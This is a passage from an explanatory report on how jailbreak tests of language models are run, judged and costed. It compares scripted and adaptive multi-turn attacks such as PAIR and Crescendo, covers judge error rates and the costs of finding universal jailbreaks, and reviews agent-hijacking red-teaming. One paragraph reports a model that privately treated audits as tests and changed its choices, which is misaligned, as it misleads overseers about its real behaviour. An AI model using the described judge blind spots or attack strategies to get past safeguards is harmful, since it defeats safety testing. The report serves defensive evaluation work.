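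The limit also holds only if the judge recognises every success. In a Security Arena scenario about confidential assessments of suppliers, the main check recorded no successes in 45 battles. A broader check, which searched each full reply for protected text, recorded 24. Some of those replies may only have repeated text the attacker had supplied, but the original zero was still weak evidence of safety.

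### When the judge also steers the attack

*ATTCK-R* points out that in an adaptive test, the judge's reliability can affect the attack as well as the score. In PAIR, if the judge misses a success, the attacker abandons a prompt that worked. If the judge wrongly reports a success, the search records it and stops, so the tester never learns whether a later prompt would have worked.

More replies also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. If the target gives 90 harmless replies, the most that PAIR's usual budget allows for one behaviour, the chance of at least one false success is:

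$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{90} \approx 0.84$$

The chance of wrongly recording a success is 2% for a single reply. If a target never fulfils any of 100 behaviours, the tester would still record about two false successes with one message per behaviour and about 84 with the longer search.

A judge's errors are not spread evenly across replies. Clear refusals probably cause very few false alarms, and borderline replies many more. When Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on Claude-2, the model produced as many as 9,000 replies, and the judge flagged none of them. With a 2% false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 180.

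An attack that makes many attempts can score well by producing borderline replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared several attacks on one model. Best-of-N, which can make thousands of attempts, had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the team adjusted each rate for the share of flagged replies that people considered harmful.

### How often judges are wrong

About half of the 100 replies that Chao and colleagues used to compare judges for PAIR were successful jailbreaks. Measured against the experts' majority view, the six judges made very different kinds of error:

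| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Rule-based check | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT, a small classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

The PAIR team chose Llama Guard over GPT-4 to judge whether jailbreaks had succeeded because they considered false alarms worse than missed jailbreaks. They describe Llama Guard's false-alarm rate as the lowest, but it was 7% and BERT's was 4%. The sample had only about 50 harmless replies, so that difference is one or two replies. Llama Guard also missed nearly half of the jailbreaks, so PAIR's published success rates may be too low.

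Newer judges do better on similar data. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the reply answers each one. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless replies in the first set and 3.9% in the second. On the second set, which contained no outright refusals, a method that gives one overall verdict was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

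Some automatic judges miss successful attacks far more often than they wrongly flag harmless replies. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), human reviewers labelled 600 attempted jailbreaks. Measured against those labels, the automatic judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies but missed 23.6% of successful attacks. It missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so using its results to compare the two subjects would make the biology safeguards look better than they are.

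Estimates of a judge's accuracy depend heavily on which replies researchers include. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, reports an F1 score of 0.99 for a judge that combines several model calls. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. But another judge had already flagged every reply in that sample, so it contained few easy refusals. Across the whole study, people labelled 6,642 flagged replies and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. These results are better evidence of how far to trust a reported success than of a judge's accuracy on ordinary replies.

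#### Judging whole conversations

Most of these comparisons used single messages and replies. For *ATTCK-R*, two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 279 multi-turn conversations. The best of three judges had an F1 score of 86%, and the team used it for its results. The other two had scores of 66% and 62%.

In the human check of MultiBreak described earlier, the GPT judge agreed with the reviewers on 91% of conversations with GPT-4.1-mini but on only 13% of those with the small DeepSeek model. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests defences against multi-turn attacks, found only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts. In MT-JailBench, the choice of judge changed which attack ranked first.

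A longer conversation can make it harder to see what the attacker wants. *ObjexMT* (2025) asked six models to infer the attacker's objective from a transcript. The models were 15 to 20 percentage points less accurate on conversations with five or six user messages than on those with one or two, yet they remained confident. Most safety tests tell the judge which behaviour to look for, so this problem should affect them less.

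### A small pilot with three judges

In *ADVERSA*, the 15-conversation pilot study described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both the targets and the judges. All three scored every reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). An attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a reply 4 or more.

A shorter account of *ADVERSA* reports that pairs of judges gave the same score for 41% to 60% of replies. Most disagreements were minor ones about whether a refusal was firm or soft, and in all four successful attacks every judge gave a score of at least 4. The March 2026 version of *ADVERSA* states that the judges received only the latest reply, but the shorter account states that they received the whole conversation. Another team would need to know which account is correct before it could repeat the test.

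An attacker can also change during a test. In the pilot's runs of up to 30 turns, the attacker model gradually abandoned its task and copied the target's friendly tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights. A tester who counted those turns as attacks would have overestimated the target's resistance. The attacker had learned only from single-message examples, which probably explains the drift. In the main experiment, conversations were limited to ten turns and the attacker was instructed to stay on task.

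Five conversations per target give very imprecise success rates. Claude Opus 4.6's two failures in five are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 77%, and the other models' one failure in five is compatible with a rate from 4% to 62%.

### Remedies and their limits

A tester can use one judge during the attack and another for the final score. An attack that has learned to exploit the first judge's mistakes is then scored by a judge it has not adapted to. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents, also uses different judges to build its test cases and to score the final results. Its team inspected equal numbers of reported successes and failures, and agreed with the first judge in 94% of cases and with the second in 98%. In every error they found, the judge had wrongly reported a success.

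A second judge may make the same mistakes as the first, however. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. And if a false alarm ends the search, a final judge can't recover what the attacker might have found by continuing. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

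If people have labelled enough replies, a tester can correct the score for the judge's errors. The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues for one attempt per request can be rearranged to estimate the true rate $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the earlier example, the judge measured 46% for target A and 60% for target B. Using the judge's error rates for each target, the formula gives 50% for both. The tester needs separate error rates for each target and attack, and small samples make those rates uncertain too. The formula doesn't apply directly to a search that stops at the first reported success.

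Human reviewers need to check failures as well as successes, because checking only the successes can't reveal what the judge missed. If reviewers check a random 50 of 900 reported failures and find no missed successes, the true share of missed successes could still be about 7%, or more than 60 of the 900. Reviewers also make mistakes, and the experts who labelled replies for PAIR agreed only 95% of the time.

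Rescoring saved transcripts can show how much a result depends on the judge. When Jain and colleagues applied their broader check to the original 945 battles, successes rose from 108 to 152. GPT-5.4 failed slightly more often than Opus under the main check (9.5% vs. 7.9%), but Opus failed more often under the broader one (15.2% vs. 10.8%). Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

The transcripts also revealed a fault in one of the main checks. The check ignored text that looked like part of a refusal, but one of the words it used to identify refusals was also part of the protected email address. It could therefore have missed a reply that gave the address away.

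Transcripts can't show how the attacker would have continued if a different judge had guided it, or how an updated target would reply now. Publishing them in full can also spread working attacks. *ADVERSA* withholds its attack prompts for this reason, although researchers can request them. Readers of the public files can therefore check the judges' scores but not how good the attacks were.

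## What each kind of test costs

More attempts, repeated runs and a second judge can make a result more reliable, but each adds to the cost. Writing a good set of scripts is expensive, but running them is cheap. An adaptive attacker usually takes less work to set up but needs many more model calls each time it runs. Which method is cheaper depends mainly on how many models the tester will examine and how long the scripts stay useful.

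Let $F$ be the one-time cost of building the test, and let a run be one pass through all the behaviours on one version of a target. After $n$ runs, the total cost is:

$$C(n) = F + n\,(c_T + c_A + c_J)$$

The terms in brackets are the costs of the target, the attacker and the judge in one run. With a fixed script, $c_A$ is zero. Companies usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, so each term has the form that *AutoAdv* (2025) uses for multi-turn attacks:

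$$c = \frac{p_{\text{in}} N_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}} N_{\text{out}}}{10^6}$$

Here $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens read and written, and the two $p$ values are prices per million tokens. The time people spend writing scripts adds to $F$, and the time they spend checking replies adds to the cost of each run.

### Why long conversations cost more

The testing program has to send the target the whole conversation history again with every new message. If each message has $u$ tokens and each reply has $r$, the target reads this many tokens in a conversation of $T$ turns:

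$$N_{\text{in}} = Tu + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}(u + r)$$

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The table assumes messages of 100 tokens, replies of 400, and invented prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written:

| Turns | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,500 | 2,000 | $0.03 |
| 10 | 23,500 | 4,000 | $0.09 |
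| 20 | 97,000 | 8,000 | $0.27 |

Going from 10 turns to 20 quadruples the input tokens but only triples the bill, because output tokens, which are more expensive, only double. Many providers also offer caching, which stores the processed history and makes rereading it cheaper.

Conversation length can also rule out a test. Russinovich and colleagues tried to extend Crescendo to 30 rounds against a defence that makes the target write out its thoughts, but they had to give up because the conversations exceeded the 32,000 tokens their version of GPT-4 could handle.

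### Calls per behaviour

The table counts the model calls for one behaviour. The script has five messages, and the judge scores only the last reply. PAIR uses its default settings.

| Test | Target | Attacker | Judges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-message script | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| PAIR, at its limit | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |
| Crescendomation, ten runs of ten rounds | 100 | 100 | 100–300 | 300–500 |

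A round of Crescendomation takes three calls if the target refuses and five if it doesn't, because two more judges then assess the reply. One hundred rounds therefore take 500 calls if the target never refuses and 300 if it always does. The published algorithm has no rule for ending a run after a success. Adding one would often save many calls, since the quickest success on most of the 15 tasks that Russinovich and colleagues devised took fewer than five turns.

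PAIR and Crescendomation make similar numbers of target calls, but Crescendomation's calls are much longer on average. With the message lengths assumed above, PAIR's target, which receives no conversation history, would process 9,000 tokens in 90 calls, while Crescendomation's target would process 235,000 in 100. The many-shot jailbreak that Russinovich and colleagues used for comparison took 33,000 tokens in a single call with the recommended 128 examples.

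Fixed attacks also become expensive when there are enough of them. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI had 1,500 attack templates, 360 harmful requests and four models, and testing every combination would have taken 2.16 million tests. It first tried every template on only 40 of the requests, which took 240,000 tests, and continued only with the templates that did well.

### Limits, averages and the cost of a success

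Searches that stop at the first success usually use fewer calls than their limit allows. In tests by He and colleagues, PAIR could make up to 100 target calls per behaviour. It averaged 28.5 against Llama 3.1 8B and 78.8 against gpt-oss-120b, with each failed search counted as 100.

A few searches can take far more rounds than the average. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes an attack that continues until it succeeds. The median number of rounds was in single digits for 31 of 40 models, but the longest search took 926 rounds. A tester who sets a low limit on rounds saves most of the money but wrongly records the hardest cases as safe.

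Averages can also leave out the failures. Chao and colleagues report the number of target calls per success, counting only the searches that succeeded. If each failed search used all 90 calls, the average for all behaviours is:

$$\bar{q} = \text{ASR} \cdot q_s + (1 - \text{ASR}) \cdot 90$$

where $q_s$ is the published figure. Dividing $\bar{q}$ by the ASR gives the number of calls the tester pays for to obtain each success:

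| Target | ASR | Published calls per success | Calls per behaviour, failures included | Calls paid for per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 20 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 58 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 89 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 88 | about 2,900 |
| Claude-2 | 0% | – | 90 | – |

Claude Instant looks easier to break than GPT-4 by the published figure because its three successes came early. With the failures included, a success on Claude Instant took about 24 times as many calls as one on GPT-4. Even this corrected figure depends as much on the target as on the attack, so it can't show which of two test methods is more efficient unless both were run on the same targets and behaviours. An attack that obtains only the easiest behaviours can need very few calls per success and still be a poor test.

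Target calls are also only part of the cost. In the comparison by He and colleagues, an attack called ReNeLLM needed 3.9 target calls per behaviour on average, but it can call its attacker model several times before it sends a single prompt. In a separate test that allowed at most 20 target calls, it averaged 18.7 attacker calls, and TAP averaged 49.6. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting calls leaves out token prices and the work of writing templates by hand. Fang and colleagues measured tokens instead and found that PAIR used far more per query than some attacks with competitive success rates.

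### Published costs

The best-known price comes from the July 2024 version of the PAIR paper, which reports an average of $0.026 and 34 seconds per successful attack on Vicuna. The figure is now of historical interest, and it was never typical because Vicuna was the easiest of the seven targets.

*The Trojan Example* (2025) estimates $0.0185 for five rounds against GPT-4o and presents this as less than two cents per jailbreak. But this is the cost of one attempt, so if half of the attempts failed, each success would cost 3.7 cents. The target accounts for 97% of the estimate, which doesn't include the cost of a judge.

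Conversations cost more. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), pursuing one objective with one type of conversation cost $0.30 to $1.20, including retries and judging. Each conversation had up to four turns, and attempts that succeeded early were at the lower end of that range.

Judging can be the largest expense. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a system that develops attack strategies once and then reuses them on other models. Its two development runs cost $115.85 together, and 54% to 72% of the money went to having three judges score every sample. Testing each additional model cost $1 to $3.

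An adaptive attacker can also require a lot of one-time work, if someone has to train it. *AutoPI* (2026) compares attackers for prompt injection by the computing time they use. One of them, CtH, used 1.8 GPU-seconds per attempt after 78 GPU-hours of training. The training added 2.8 GPU-seconds per attempt when spread over 99,000 attempts, but would have added about 280 over 1,000, so training an attacker is worthwhile only for large or repeated tests.

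These costs are all for computing. Human testers cost much more. In Scale AI's 2024 study, up to three people spent up to half an hour each on a behaviour. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, that comes to up to $75 per behaviour, not counting the time to check the results.

### When scripts become cheaper

Suppose a company wants to test each new version of its model on 200 behaviours. It can pay people $60 per script to write and check a five-message script for each behaviour, then run every script ten times. Or it can use a live attacker that works like Crescendomation, with ten runs of ten rounds per behaviour. The prices are invented, and the message lengths and token prices are the same as above. Each attacker call has 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, and each judge call has 1,000 and 100. The example assumes that the target never refuses.

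| | Scripts | Live attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Building the test, once | $12,000 | $0 |
| Target, per version | $62 | $174 |
| Attacker, per version | $0 | $120 |
| Judges, per version | $6 | $180 |
| **Total per version** | **$68** | **$474** |

The scripts save $406 per version, so they become cheaper overall with the 30th version. But scripts age, and the company has to replace some of them. If a refresh costs $R$ and is due every $m$ versions, the break-even point is approximately:

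$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_{\text{live}} - c_{\text{script}} - R/m}$$

Replacing a quarter of the scripts costs $3,000. If the company does this every ten versions, the saving shrinks to $106 per version, and the scripts don't pay for themselves until the 114th version. If it does this every five versions, the replacements cost more than the scripts save, and the live attacker is always cheaper.

The result changes again if people have to read the transcripts, because a live attacker produces new messages for every version and checking them may take longer. If review took 20 extra hours per version at $50 an hour, the scripts would pay off by the 15th version, even if they were refreshed every five versions. In this example, the hours people spend writing and reviewing affect the total cost far more than the price of tokens.

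Machine-generated scripts can pay off much sooner. *AutoRISE* reports costs of about $116 to develop the attacks and $2 for each further model. At those prices, a live attacker costing $30 per model would cost more in total from the fifth model onward. These calculations leave out what the two tests find, and a lower price doesn't make up for missing important failures.

### Cost as a measure of safeguard strength

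The cost of breaking a model can itself show how strong its safeguards are. Computer security has long used the idea of a work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break a system. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply it to language models by measuring the computation needed to reach a chosen ASR, such as 50%:

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\,\bar{C}(\lambda) : \text{ASR}(\lambda) \ge 0.5\,\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the limit on attempts, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ is the average computation that the target, attacker and judge together use per behaviour. If the ASR never reaches 50% within the largest budget, the required computation counts as infinite.

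They compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had received extra safety training. The training raised the compute needed to reach 50% from 31 to 45 trillion operations with PAIR, and from 21 to 25 trillion with a set of templates. But it also made a third attack feasible. GCG, which uses the model's internals to search for a string of characters that gets past its safeguards, never reached 50% on the ordinary version but did so on the safety-trained one after 189 trillion operations. Within a single model, the compute needed also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm, so an average may hide a category that takes much less compute to attack.

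*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the attack of the same name, evaluates its defence by how much it increases the effort needed for a successful attack. The paper divides the average effort per behaviour, including failures, by the ASR, and compares the result with that for the undefended model. The defence multiplied the effort per success by 5.2 for Crescendo, 6.4 for X-Teaming and 122 for an attack called ICON. The ICON figure is uncertain because the attack succeeded on only two of 120 behaviours (1.7%) against the defended model, and a third success would have reduced the multiple to about 80. Effort is measured in turns for some attacks and whole attempts for others, so only the multiples are comparable.

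*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and effort in one score by giving less credit for successes that took more calls. A low score can therefore mean either that the attack often failed or that it needed many calls to succeed. Reporting the attack success rate and the number of calls separately avoids this ambiguity.

FAR.AI measures safeguard strength as the expected cost, in dollars, of finding a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that works on at least 75% of the requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The calculation assumes an attacker who tries techniques in random order. The attacker first tests each technique on eight requests, then tests those that work on at least half of them on about 100. The calculation also accounts for techniques that are nearly identical.

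In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated with 95% confidence that finding one in any single field, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. Both models have the same lower limit, so it can't be used to tell which is stronger. Changing the quick test's settings moved the estimates considerably, from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini in a typical field, but the order of the models stayed the same.

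The dollar amounts apply only to this kind of attacker, who already has FAR.AI's tools and pays nothing for labour. When an experienced tester chose the combinations, 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so a skilled attacker would probably have spent much less. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much, so the $14,200 doesn't show what an adaptive attacker would need to spend. Dollar figures also depend on the target's token prices. If a company halved its prices, its model would look half as strong with the same safeguards.

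## How testers use the two methods and whether their verdicts agree

Scripts and adaptive attackers may not always agree about which of two models is safer, so a buyer may not be able to simply use the cheaper test. In MT-JailBench, the ranking of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed even from one live attack to another. The largest recent study of whether the test method changes the ranking, from Cisco, compares adaptive conversations with single prompts rather than with scripts.

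### Fifteen models ranked in two ways

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 1,456 conversations in total, about 97 per model, in which the attacker could adapt its messages from turn to turn. The attacker's strategies included role-play, rephrasing after a refusal and Crescendo. They tested the models without the instructions and filters that a finished product would add.

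The ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. The table shows the eight models whose two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, along with Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate with single prompts:

| Target | Single prompts | Adaptive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
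| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Gemini 3 Pro looks safer than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but in conversations, attacks on Gemini succeeded about nine times as often as attacks on Nova. The two tests give opposite results about which model is safer in 13 of the table's 36 pairs. Some of these reversals, such as the one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, involve differences too small to matter. The share of reversed pairs would probably be lower across all 15 models, because the table contains those with the largest gaps.

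Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its attack success rate (ASR) in both tests, though by far more in conversations. ASR varied much more between models than between attack strategies. The average ranged only from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play, but for each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

The change in ranking doesn't show what adaptation contributed, because the conversations also had several turns, and with 2,006 prompts and about 97 conversations per model, the two tests can't have matched their requests one for one. The rates of all three Nova models fell, whereas every model's rate would have risen if the conversations had simply been harder to resist. The Nova models may be unusually weak against the kinds of request that were common among the single prompts. A third test, using fixed multi-turn scripts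 on the same requests, would have helped to separate these explanations.

The conversation figures are also hard to interpret because Conley and Chang count attacks rather than conversations, and there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.16% could mean that attacks succeeded in roughly 11% of conversations, if the successes were clustered, or in as many as 54%, if they were spread out. Conley and Chang took the verdicts from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and they don't report the judge's error rate.

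Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models can't resist attacks without outside protection. In its summary of the study, Cisco argues for guardrails outside the model and mentions its product AI Defense. It also describes the new results as continuing a pattern from *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), in which attacks spread over a conversation succeeded against eight open models two to ten times as often as single prompts did. The Nova models are an exception to that pattern.

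A single-prompt test can also fail to show differences between models. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), single-message attacks had a 0% success rate against four models. When the attacker spread the request over four turns, the rates ranged from 5.0% to 75.7%, even with a monitor on the conversation. The single-message attacks were too weak to reveal these differences.

### Fixed and live messages about the same questions

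A medical test comes closer to comparing scripts with adaptive attackers. Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, started from 466 questions that a patient might ask a chatbot, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound. They continued each conversation for three more turns, in one of three ways:

- **Fixed:** GPT-4o-mini wrote the follow-up messages once, adding urgency, then a false claim of authority, then emotional pressure.
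- **Fixed order, live wording:** A model kept those three tactics in the same order but rewrote each message after reading the target's reply.
- **Live:** An attacker model chose its own tactics, with instructions to obtain harmful medical information.

A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe. These are the shares of unsafe replies from GPT-4.1-mini:

| Messages | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
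|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| Fixed order, live wording | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| Live | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |

Rewording the messages to suit the replies made almost no difference by the fourth turn. Sheoran and Hao attribute the live attacker's 19-point lead to its freedom to choose tactics. But they found that 51.1% of its messages in the second turn only restated the request, and by then it already had nearly all of its lead. A script that restated the request might have done as well. The attacker also had different instructions, and the same model served as attacker and judge, so the choice of tactics may explain only part of the lead.

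The live attacker revealed a large difference between two targets. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar shares of unsafe replies to the first question (34.8% and 31.8%), but by the fourth turn the share had risen to 78.8% for GPT-4.1-mini and fallen to 4.1% for Claude. Sheoran and Hao ran the fixed script only on GPT-4.1-mini, so their experiment doesn't show whether a script would have missed this difference. A script might well have revealed some of it, because Claude explicitly described the live attacker's messages as manipulation in 38.8% of its fourth replies and could have recognised scripted pressure in the same way.

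The size of the difference also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5's unsafe share at the second turn was 49.4% when it wrote the messages itself and 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. The later turns of that test are unusable because Claude refused to write 32.2% of the third messages and 53.9% of the fourth, and the program sent its refusals to the target as if a patient had written them.

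### When the other person isn't an attacker

Someone who is ill or in distress may keep pressing a chatbot for an answer without any intention of getting past its safeguards. The tester then wants to know how often such people receive harmful replies, which is a different quantity from the success rate of a determined attacker. Let $w_u$ be the share of users who behave in way $u$, and $p_u$ the chance that they receive a harmful reply. The rate for ordinary users is an average, while an attacker can choose whichever behaviour works best:

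$$R_{\text{users}} = \sum_u w_u\, p_u, \qquad R_{\text{attacker}} = \max_u p_u$$

Suppose 95% of patients accept the chatbot's first answer, which is harmful 1% of the time. The other 5% press on for several turns and receive a harmful answer 60% of the time. About 4% of all patients therefore receive a harmful answer, but a test in which every simulated patient pressed on would give a rate of 60%. Both figures are useful, since the patients who press on may be the most vulnerable. But a company that confused them would misjudge the risk by a factor of 15.

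The live attacker in MultiTurnPSB plays a patient, but it was told to find the most effective message rather than the one a worried person would most likely send. The version that follows a fixed order but words each message live is closer to a simulated patient, and its result at the fourth turn was almost the same as the script's (59.7% and 58.6%). For this model and these questions, a fixed dialogue seems to have adequately replaced a user who follows the same emotional course and reacts to each reply. But both the script and the live-wording version assume that every patient escalates in the same order. Real patients might take the chatbot's advice, change the subject or leave, so neither figure estimates how often patients receive unsafe answers.

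Either method can be the more realistic one. A script made from real conversations preserves how people write, but it can't answer the target's questions, such as how deep a wound is. A simulated user can, which probably matters more in long conversations about mental health, where a person's mood may depend on what the chatbot has just written. But the simulated user may be unlike any real one. The attacker model in *ADVERSA* drifted into thanking its target, and a simulated patient could similarly become too agreeable. A tester can check for this by comparing simulated messages with those of real users in similar situations.

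OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests with simulated users in its health section, separately from its jailbreak tests. OpenAI calls these tests "dynamic" and the users "adversarial", which suggests that the simulated users react to the model's replies and push it towards mistakes. Such a test is better suited to finding out how a model handles difficult conversations than to measuring how often they go wrong.

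Unrealistic messages can also alert the target that it is being tested. A post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge concluded that the model had privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The post criticises the card for giving little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audit covered the model's general conduct rather than jailbreaks, but the same problem could affect any safety test. If a target behaves better when it suspects a test, both scripts and simulated users will make it look safer than it is.

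### A reassuring result that new attacks overturned

Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show that a good score on known attacks can quickly become misleading. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) examined an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each scenario, the agent came across hidden instructions to do something harmful while working on an ordinary task. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a public test with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking software.

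This version of the model was much more resistant to known attacks than the one before it, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a red-teaming exercise to develop attacks specifically for this model. The team developed them on a random selection of the office tasks and kept the rest for testing. On those unseen tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

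The new attacks were adaptive in the older sense, because people had developed them for this target, but they didn't have to react to individual replies during the final test. The low score on known attacks was misleading because those attacks were old. A tester could have corrected the score, at least for a time, by using a new fixed set.

CAISI separately measured the effect of repeating attacks and found that the average success rate across five tasks rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so CAISI recommends reporting each one separately. The average could fall because the agent had stopped sending harmless emails, even if it still ran malicious programs.

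The tests involved hidden instructions rather than conversations, and the model is now old. But Nasr and colleagues later found the same kind of reversal for most of the 12 defences they examined, including several against jailbreaks. The opposite reversal is also possible, because an adaptive attacker may never try an old attack that still works. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked, unchanged, on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

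### What testers publish

The security firm Gray Swan combines the two methods by running public competitions, where people write attacks live, and using them as a source for its benchmarks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the latest version offers $300,000 in prizes and focuses on AI agents. In the November 2026 challenge, success rates ranged from 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, so these rates aren't comparable with rates per conversation.

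Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the benchmark results. Two of its 17 benchmarks test safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons, using both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. Each covers 54 models. These are the success rates within one attempt for three models released in November 2026:

| Target | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
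| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. Since the items exist before the test, at least part of each attack is fixed. The tracker's overview doesn't specify whether later messages in a multi-turn attack change with the target's replies. The headline rates combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so two models with the same rate could have different weaknesses.

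Developers' reports also mix the methods. The GPT-6 Astra card has separate sections for "static" and multi-turn jailbreak tests, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month later, lists only a multi-turn test under jailbreaks. Readers need to know whether the multi-turn messages are scripted or live before they can compare OpenAI's results with those of other tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of the same model. Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is more permissive and available only to approved users. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests, including those for user wellbeing, on Mythos, so the results are for a configuration that most customers don't use. For Fable, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.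 The strength of that finding depends on who searched, what access they had and how long they spent.

Fixed prompts are especially useful for monitoring a model after its release. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio regularly reruns the same 542 prompts, known as BioTIER, on models from ten developers. Some of the prompts are hazardous and others harmless, so the test also detects models that refuse too much. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most scores hardly changed between early October and early November 2026. But one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%, which the prompts can't explain because they were the same each time.

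### Finding a failure, repairing it and searching again

A tester can use an adaptive attacker to find failures, saved attacks to check the repair, and a second search to find out whether the repair was too narrow. In the shop, the cycle could work like this:

1. An adaptive attacker searches for ways to obtain the staff code and other secrets.
2. The tester saves every successful conversation, along with the assistant's version and settings.
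3. The tester gives most of the saved attacks to the developers, who repair the assistant, and keeps the rest back.
4. The tester replays all the saved attacks several times on the old and new versions.
5. The tester sends both versions the same set of harmless questions.
6. The attacker searches again on the new version, with at least the same budget as before.

Keeping some attacks back serves the same purpose as CAISI's unseen tasks. If the developers' examples no longer work but the others do, the repair has probably covered only those examples. The new search tests this more severely, because the attacker can look for ways around the repair:

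| Saved attacks | New search | Harmless questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some still work | Not yet needed | – | The repair is incomplete |
| All fail | Finds similar attacks | Answered normally | The repair is too narrow |
| All fail | Finds nothing | Often refused | The repair blocks too much |
| All fail | Finds nothing | Answered normally | The repair holds against this attacker and budget |

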